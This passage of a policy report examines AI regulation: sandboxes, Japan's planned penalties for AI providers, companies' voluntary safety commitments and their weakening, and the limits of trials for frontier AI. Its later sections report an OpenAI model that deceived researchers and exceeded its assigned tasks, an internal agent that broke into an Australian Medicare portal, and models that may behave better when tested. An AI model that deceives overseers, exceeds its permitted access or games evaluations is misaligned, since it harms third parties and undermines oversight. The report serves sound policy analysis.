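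Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue against writing detailed standards too early. They think some legal uncertainty gives engineers and officials room to work out what a vague duty such as "robustness" means for a particular product. An early standard could lock in the wrong test and soon need replacing. This argument is reasonable when applied to recruitment software, whose makers can correct mistakes as they learn. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, because regulators might not learn what the standard should require until the disaster has happened.

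Another group of scholars wants regulators to treat learning, rather than innovation, as the main purpose of a sandbox. Regulators can design a trial to answer a question, but nobody can design a sandbox that reliably produces innovation. One proposal is to admit companies partly according to how much legal uncertainty their trial could resolve. Another is to run exploratory sandboxes while the rules are unsettled, then switch to trials that test whether the rules work. Colombia's data protection authority showed that this approach can lead to official guidance when it issued its first guidelines on AI and personal data in 2024, after an AI sandbox focused on privacy.

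### Data, publication and a duty to respond

In 2025, Hilary Allen, a critic of fintech sandboxes, reviewed their first decade and found limited evidence that benefits to participants had led to better regulation. Drawing on this and related work, Buscemi and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide in advance what they want to learn, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a way for findings to change rules.

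The EU meets some of these conditions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), national authorities must report each year on their sandboxes, including lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the AI Act. They must also publish the reports or summaries of them. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so if one opens on the August 2027 deadline, its first report won't be due until August 2028.

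Much of the useful detail will be in the exit reports on individual trials, which the Commission can see only if the company agrees. Under the act, the Commission must take the annual reports into account "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to answer each recommendation. A national authority could therefore report the same problem every year without getting a reply.

Japan's sandbox law is stronger on this point because it requires ministers to review the rule after a trial. Few trials have led to reform, though. If ministers publicly explained their decisions, outsiders could tell whether they had judged a rule sound or neglected the findings. The British government published its response to the medical AI commission 26 days after the proposals, so people can at least check its later actions against that response.

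Lessons from trials of general-purpose models have a shorter route to regulators, because the EU's AI Office supervises the developers directly and national authorities have only a small role. This could save time, but it also removes the bodies that would normally compare cases and pass on the lessons. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks, but it has no supervisory powers. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether the panel could do the work of those bodies.

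### Faster ways to learn

Government AI institutes can produce evidence much faster than a sandbox. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December and published the results 13 days after the release. These intervals show how long the public waited for results, not how long the tests took.

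The institutes can work this quickly partly because they don't have to run a competition for places or wait for a product to find customers. But their tests mostly measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. A developer can use the results to fix a model within days, though no rule has to change because of them. Under a voluntary agreement, the institute also depends on the developer to provide the model early enough.

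Compulsory incident reports lead to corrections more slowly, but they show what happens in ordinary use. Avride, for example, recalled its self-driving cars about three and a half months after crash reports led to a federal investigation. The recall corrected faulty software while the fleet was small, and the regulator didn't need a new rule. For AI models, such a system would work best if developers also had to report near misses, because waiting to learn from a very severe accident would be too dangerous.

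Officials can also update guidance without going to parliament. Japan's AI guidelines for business took about six months to write, and the ministries revised them twice in the next 11 months. This is close to the pace of model releases in 2024, though not in late 2026.

The Airlock's first recommendation could help guidance keep up with frequent updates. The MHRA wants to explain how manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan, describing future changes to a product and how they will check that each one is safe. Officials could then assess a series of updates in advance instead of starting again with every version. The plan would have to set limits, since nobody can approve a change that the manufacturer doesn't foresee. Medical device law also helps because it already binds the manufacturer, whereas a company faces no penalty for ignoring Japan's AI guidelines.

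## Why is Japan adding penalties to its AI law?

Japan cannot fine companies for ignoring its AI guidelines, or for failing to cooperate under the AI law that followed in 2025. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would introduce penalties, because it had grown more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and terrorism, and because some companies had not cooperated with its requests for information. The bill targets providers of highly capable AI, and Japan would keep using soft law for most other AI risks.

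### The case for guidelines

METI and the communications ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines cover developers, who train models and build systems; providers, who turn those systems into services; and users. The ministries ask all three to follow ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

Some advisers were already wondering whether frontier AI needed something stronger. In February 2024, lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked in a draft whether Japan should legislate on frontier models (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, 2024). Two months later the party settled on voluntary action, soft law and "the minimum necessary hard law" (自由民主党, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, 2024). In May the government's AI Strategy Team discussed developers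 of high-impact, high-risk AI under a separate heading in its paper on possible rules.

That summer the government set up a study group to decide whether Japan needed an AI law. At its first meeting, according to Jiji Press, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio asked for a design flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business. The group met seven times and issued an interim report in February 2025, which the Cabinet Office published.

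The study group saw advantages in both laws with penalties and guidelines. Penalties let officials compel a company to act, but legislators must first define exactly who and what the law covers, which takes time and makes the law hard to change. Ministries can revise guidelines quickly, but they rely on companies to comply voluntarily. The group also thought that a law without penalties could influence companies by stating their duties.

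The group also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might deter them from research and products it was never meant to stop. It concluded that the law should regulate only where the government can't expect companies to make the effort voluntarily.

This reasoning is plausible for Japanese companies, but the group also noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. It wanted the law to cover them, if necessary through their Japanese branches or representatives, so that domestic companies would not bear the costs alone. It did not explain why foreign companies would be as conscientious about a duty that carries no penalty.

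The report also lists 14 AI risks and the Japanese laws that apply to them. Copyright law covers copied drawings, for example, and the criminal code covers computer viruses. The only risk with no law listed is that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human). The group knew about this gap but left it for later, recommending that the government keep studying the rules as new risks appeared.

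The public seems to have been less patient. In a 17-country survey the group cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

### What the AI Promotion Act allows

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of it is meant to encourage AI. It created a headquarters that is led by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister, and it requires a national AI plan. It also commits the government to support research, shared computing facilities and training.

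Three provisions deal with oversight, as described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026):

- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI, including those that offer AI services, to cooperate with national and local government measures. A company that refuses faces no penalty.
- Article 16 tells the government to gather information on AI and analyse cases in which its improper use or development has violated people's rights. The government can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures", but the article doesn't let it punish anyone.
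- A supplementary provision tells the government to review how the law is working, in light of international and social changes, and to act if necessary.

Article 16 gives officials grounds to ask questions, but it works best after something has gone wrong. If officials suspect that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but no one has yet used it that way, it is doubtful whether Article 16 lets them investigate. The sector laws that Japan relies on elsewhere don't fill this gap, because they mostly regulate how people use a product, not how a developer builds or tests a model.

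The national plan has been easier to revise than the law. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and was written with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. It proposed more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

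The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the official AI guidelines issued under the new law. Companies and the public are barely involved in agile governance if each cycle gives them only a few days to reply.

### The 2026 working group

In October 2026 the government started to consider penalties. They would apply to companies that neglect to prevent cyberattacks or ignore official inquiries or orders, according to a Yomiuri newspaper report relayed by the South Korean outlet iNews24.

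The Cabinet Office left the details to a working group of seven: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Four of them had attended the meeting that concluded the earlier study, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), so the change of policy doesn't seem to come from new advisers who already wanted tougher rules.

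At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others. One suggested that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm was likely but had not yet occurred. The published summary does not name the speakers.

The members also worried about regulating. They argued that a company will hold back if it can't tell whether a rule applies to it, and that domestic companies will carry most of the burden if Japan can't enforce the rule abroad. Some warned against using AI law for problems that privacy law or a sector law could handle. Others wanted to discuss emergency orders, direct punishment where public safety was at stake, and models from unknown developers that anyone can download.

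On 11 November the officials supporting the group proposed dividing AI by capability and by risk:

| | Specified severe risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | **Binding duties in AI law** | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The severe risks are mainly cyberattacks, AI that behaves in unexpected ways, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The provider of a highly capable chatbot would therefore have binding duties to address the risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon, but existing law and guidelines would cover biased answers. This keeps the new law narrow and should reduce the chilling effect on ordinary companies.

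The capability threshold is still undecided. The EU and California use the amount of computation used to train a model, but one member of the working group expected that amount to fall and wanted officials to measure what models can do as well. The study group similarly noted in 2025 that some highly capable models were not especially large.

### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI, so outsiders can't check how far the final bill reflects what those two companies asked for.

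Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported binding rules, according to 日本時事新聞. It backed government oversight of developers of the most advanced models, with mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports. For example, Japan could count a company's existing submissions under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme, towards the company's legal duty.

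Google was more cautious. It warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a model. It wanted incident reports to fit with existing cybersecurity reporting and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it lets people download its models.

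SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, mainly asked the government to request only the information it needed, protect trade secrets, and make the rules work equally well for services run from abroad.

Each proposal benefits the company that made it, but that doesn't make it wrong. Shared evaluations would save global developers money and spare regulators much duplicate testing. Google's limit on incident reports is harder to accept. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network in another country, or tried and failed to break into one in Japan, Google's test might not require a report, even though either incident could reveal a risk from the same model in Japan.

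### The outline of 18 November

A week later the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. It began by reaffirming that regulating the development or use of AI as such would not be appropriate, and that Japan would keep trying to promote both. It then listed five things for the law to cover:

- a duty on providers to take measures that keep people safe from AI risks;
- reports to the government when serious harm occurs, and a power for the government to demand reports;
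- government powers to recommend safety measures and to order them;
- penalties for breaching the duty to report or an order;
- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates the safety of AI models.

The outline also said that guidance was no longer enough because some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or describe the inquiries, so the public can't tell how serious the lack of cooperation was. Refusing to discuss a dangerous fault would be a much stronger argument for penalties than missing the deadline for a questionnaire.

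Kyodo News had already reported, according to the Chinese site ITHome, that the government wanted to be able to act against companies that refuse to talk to it after a problem. The proposed sanctions fit this aim because they are indirect penalties, which punish a company for defying an official request or order rather than for the underlying conduct. A company with poor safeguards would first receive a recommendation, and would commit an offence only if it kept refusing to fix them. The proposal no longer included the direct penalty for neglecting to prevent cyberattacks that the government had reportedly been considering in October.

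Indirect penalties reduce much of the worry about chilling effects, because a careful company that misjudges what the law requires gets a warning and a chance to correct the mistake. Officials also don't need to list every adequate safeguard in the statute, where the list would soon be out of date. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions.

The weakness is that officials have to notice the problem first. The outline was unclear about what happens if they don't. Its list of provisions included penalties for breaching the duty to report, but its explanation of indirect penalties mentioned only companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. If the explanation is right, a company that kept quiet about a serious incident might commit no offence until somebody asked about it, and officials might not know to ask, whereas Cruise's regulators knew there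 had been a crash.

The outline was firmer about foreign companies, stating that the law should apply to any AI service that people in Japan use to a certain extent, wherever the provider is based. A Japanese company that builds a product on someone else's model would probably escape most of the duties, on the grounds that the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The group also considered exempting low-risk services designed for a narrow purpose.

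Defining the law's scope by services and Japanese users seems to leave out internal deployment, because a model that only its developer uses has no users in Japan. Models that people download and run themselves pose a similar problem, since there may be no service and no provider to give orders to. Members had raised both development and downloadable models in October, but the outline focused on service providers.

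### The draft bill

On 27 November, 30 days after its first meeting, the group discussed an outline of the bill. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

Kyodo News, as relayed by ITHome, reported that providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to stop it from overstepping its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers when no one intended it to. The law would cover companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and whose AI could cause a serious incident. People who only use AI would face no penalty. The bill would keep the outline's sequence of recommendation,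 order and penalty.

Neither agency's account gives the size of the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology news site, reports that companies that disobey orders could face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and individuals up to a year in prison. These figures need confirmation. The article also reports that officials could inspect a company's premises, name companies that fail to comply and punish false reports, and that the AI Safety Institute would judge whether safeguards were good enough.

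If the figures are right, the fine would hardly matter to the companies the bill targets. It is less than half of what NHTSA fined Cruise for incomplete crash reports. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Prison and publicity would probably worry executives more, but only if Japan can enforce the law against them.

How easily Japan could enforce an order depends on where the company is. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent Japanese subsidiaries to the hearing, so the government has offices to inspect and people to question. Enforcing an order against a company with no staff or assets in Japan would be much harder. None of these accounts mentions a power to suspend a service, the power that mattered most to Cruise. However, an order to make a model safe could have the same effect if the provider could not do so quickly.

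Japan still favors light regulation even as it adds penalties. In early December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use. Japan has also kept to soft law on intellectual property. Draft rules asking developers to disclose how they collect training data are not binding, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

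### Did agile governance fail?

One could read this as a failure of agile governance. Japan assumed that companies would cooperate without being forced to, and some didn't. This mattered because the government needed information from companies for everything else, including deciding whether the law was adequate. The study group had also seen in early 2025 that no Japanese law dealt with AI that people could no longer control, but parliament passed an act that left the gap open.

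The other reading is that the system worked as designed. Parliament included a review clause because it expected the law to need changes. METI's original model had also left room for binding law on the most serious risks, and the study group had said binding rules were for cases where voluntary effort could not be expected. The government found such a case, and eighteen months after parliament passed the act, there was an outline of a bill to amend it.

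The evidence better supports the second reading as an account of how Japan revises its policy. Many governments take longer than 18 months to agree that a new law isn't working. But the law has not changed yet. Faisal expects the bill to go to the ordinary session of parliament that opens in January 2027, so even a very quick vote would come about 20 months after the original act. Companies may then get time to prepare, as they did with shared scooters.

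The review clause is probably only part of the reason Japan is acting. It sets no deadline and doesn't say what evidence should trigger a review, so ministers could have waited. They acted after more capable models appeared and fears of AI-assisted attacks grew. Japan's sandbox has hosted hardly any AI and doesn't seem to have contributed. A government can't count on such clear warnings before a disaster, and if a disaster had happened in the first year, a prompt review afterwards couldn't have undone the harm.

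The first reading is right on a narrower point: it was a mistake to ask for information without the power to require it. Parliament could have attached an indirect penalty to Article 16 in 2025. Companies that answered the government's questions would have faced only paperwork and some risk to their trade secrets. The study group's concern that strict rules would scare Japanese companies away from research was a reasonable argument against detailed technical duties, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to answer an official inquiry. With the power to require answers, the government might have known by the summer of 2026 what the uncooperative companies had declined to tell it.

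## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety commitments?

Some companies would not answer even Japan's voluntary requests for information. Frontier developers have made much bigger promises to governments, including to test their models, protect them from theft and stop if the risks become too great. Researchers found public evidence that companies had kept about half of the promises they made to the US government in 2023. Several of the largest developers have since weakened their promises to stop.

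### Four rounds of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). An executive order on AI followed, but the government later rescinded it, while the commitments remained in place.

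At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

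In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a common set of questions about their own safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The latest round is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

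- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

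The companies agreed on deadlines only on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

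Most earlier soft law on AI had even weaker enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) catalogued 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019, only about 30% of which publicly mentioned an enforcement mechanism.

### Which promises companies kept

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 short items, each taken from the original text. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company one point for each item that the evidence supported. Two researchers scored everything separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

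The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Scores for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Average score | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies without such products still got points |
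| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Little, since a reward attracts nobody unless people hear about it |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Companies may keep security measures secret |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Companies may share it without announcing it |

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and some signatories hardly train models, so they had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence for two of the three items on weight security, so a need for secrecy doesn't explain why 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9% for this promise, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no full marks.)

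Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Commitments with less commercial appeal scored lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

It is hard to tell whether the White House commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better match for the first group's business practices. If so, those companies were partly promising what they already did.

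Nobody was assigned to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues consider this a central design flaw and suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making such promises. The 2026 accord improves on this by adding auditors and dates, but each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft on behalf of the FAA had a similar conflict of interest, but they at least also answered to a regulator. Unless the companies publish the auditors' findings, outsiders will have to judge the accord from whatever evidence the companies release, as they did with the 2023 commitments.

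### What the safety frameworks promise

One of the Seoul promises, to publish a framework, was easier to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one.

A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

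All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Many hedged major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", so nobody could later show that the company had broken its promise. These frameworks also left it unclear who would make the final decision.

Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and the benchmark builds on earlier work by one of the study's authors. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median company's score.

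The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and each expert decided how to weight the evidence, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. More concretely, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

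### How companies rewrite their promises

A company that revises its safety framework may be doing the right thing. Agile governance depends on revision, and a developer that finds that one of its safety tests is useless should replace it. Outsiders, however, have difficulty telling this kind of revision from a weakening of the company's commitments.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned about each important change. By a strict standard, that reader would have missed 64% of them. By a lenient standard, which accepts a vague mention of the subject, the figure was 30%. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening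 them. By the strict standard, the reader would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

An AI model did the first round of classification, and no one else independently checked Zhu's decisions. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, which raises the 75% figure. But the three-to-one majority would shrink to an even split only if many commitments were mixed in this way.

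Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy showing every change. But it has withdrawn the earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, another safety document, so readers can't check its list of changes to that document against the originals.

In version 3.0 of its main safety policy, Anthropic retreated from an earlier commitment to pause, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore that commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both still endorse the option of slowing or pausing development, but they would do so only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

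### Why a company may not stop alone

A small example shows why a company might want everyone to be careful but refuse to go first. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. Each can test its new model fully, which costs 5, or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets 70 and the careful company gets 30. Rushing also damages a company's reputation, which costs it 10.

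| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 25, B earns 60 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 60, B earns 25 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by rushing. B is in the same position, so both rush and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 45 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that rushes gains 20 in sales and saves 5 on testing, so a reputational cost of 10 isn't enough to stop it.

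Now suppose the government fines a company 20 for rushing a release. Rushing then costs 30 and gains 25, so both companies test their models and earn 45. Both are better off than without the rule, which is why a company can sincerely ask for regulation and still refuse to act alone. But if the government catches fewer than three-quarters of rushed releases, the expected fine falls below 15 and rushing becomes profitable again.

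The numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason to regulate. The example may also overstate how many customers would leave the careful company. If it would lose less than 5 of its market share, the damage to reputation would be enough to keep both companies careful.

### A shelved model and a late email

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

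This is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release. But OpenAI probably gave up less by this decision than a cautious company does in the example. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions. It also badly needed to rebuild trust after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the day after OpenAI's confirmation that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

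In the other case, OpenAI was slow to report a failure. An agent that it was using internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

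- 19 June: the agent broke in.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff found the email during a daily check.
- Nine days after the email: the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

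Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened. A duty to report known incidents would not have shortened that period, but better monitoring might have. The other 29 days are much harder to excuse. Under the American rules for self-driving cars, a company has five days to report a serious crash.

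The 2023 commitments asked companies to share information about risks but set no deadline, so OpenAI did not clearly break a promise. It had the highest score in the study of those commitments, including the point for sharing information with government. It earned that point through an agreement with an American agency, but that agreement did not help warn Australia.

Reputation was also a weaker incentive in the Medicare case. Customers notice when a company releases a model that deceives them, but Australian officials did not know about the breach until OpenAI told them. A company that finds such an incident in its own records can protect its reputation, at least for a while, by keeping quiet.

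### When soft commitments hold

Companies are more likely to keep a promise if their competitors take on the same burden. Labelling AI-made images and audio is an example. The eight companies in the White House study that made such products scored an average of 84% on labelling. Six of them sit on the steering committee of an industry group that sets a technical standard for labels. A company that follows the standard loses little advantage to its rivals, and a common format is more useful than eight different ones.

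Companies can also value a regulator's approval. All six companies testing self-driving cars in Pennsylvania applied for a permit they didn't legally need. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

Large customers can turn a promise into a contractual duty. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy a model without an independent audit, and sue if the developer had misled it. But a customer may want fewer safeguards. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Anthropic refused to drop its limits, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Commercial pressure seems to have had more effect on earlier limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind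 and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

Insurers could have a similar influence by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. This should work best for frequent, modest losses, which give an insurer enough data to set a price. It is less promising for a catastrophe that has never happened and could cost more than the insurer can pay.

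The threat of law may be the strongest of these pressures, but its force depends on whether companies believe it. In October 2026, the White House task force overseeing the accord told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government had already shown in June that it could act, when the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Yet Trump has resisted new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, which makes the threat of legislation less convincing.

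The European Union and California have already attached legal duties to AI companies' safety frameworks. Australia may follow. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach has given the Australian government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

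## Can supervised trials reveal and contain catastrophic AI risks?

A supervised trial produces evidence where a voluntary commitment produces only a promise, but the trial itself can go wrong. Trial and error is a safe way to learn when five conditions hold:

- Harm is bounded, so there is a known limit to the damage that the worst failure can do.
- Harm is visible, so somebody who can act on it notices it soon.
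- Harm is attributable, so investigators can tell which product failed and who is responsible.
- Harm is reversible, so the regulator can stop the product and most of the damage can be repaired.
- The trial resembles later use closely enough for its results to carry over.

Japan's early drone deliveries came close to meeting all five conditions. Self-driving cars did worse, as the Uber and Cruise crashes showed, but the authorities could still take the cars off the road.

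### Frontier AI against the five conditions

Capping the number of users limits some harms but not others. If a hospital tests a chatbot on 50 patients, at most 50 people get bad advice. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a trial with 50 users is safe only if none of them wants to make one, and the number of possible victims does not depend on the number of users.

Internal deployment makes harm harder to detect because only the developer's staff monitor the model. Misuse can also take a long time to become visible. Someone who gets useful help with an attack during a trial may not carry it out until the following year, after the trial has ended with no harm recorded.

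Harm is difficult to attribute when several models and people contribute to it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) argues in a briefing book for policymakers that AI risks emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, rather than from one technology or actor. For example, no developer would see the whole attack if an attacker used one company's model to find a weakness in a network, another's to write an email that tricks an employee, and a downloaded model for whatever the first two refuse to do.

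Whether a release is reversible depends mostly on who holds the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that thieves could steal the weights of closed ones. A trial that starts with a few trusted users therefore stays limited and reversible only while the developer controls all copies of the weights.

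Even ordinary AI products can behave differently after a trial ends. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but much worse in hospitals. The gap between trial results and real-world behavior is likely to be wider for misuse, because criminals don't take part in regulators' trials. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do.

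### What a clean record proves

If a product fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that remains reasonably possible after n uses without a failure. When p is small, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

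The table applies the rule to a service with 100 million uses a day:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
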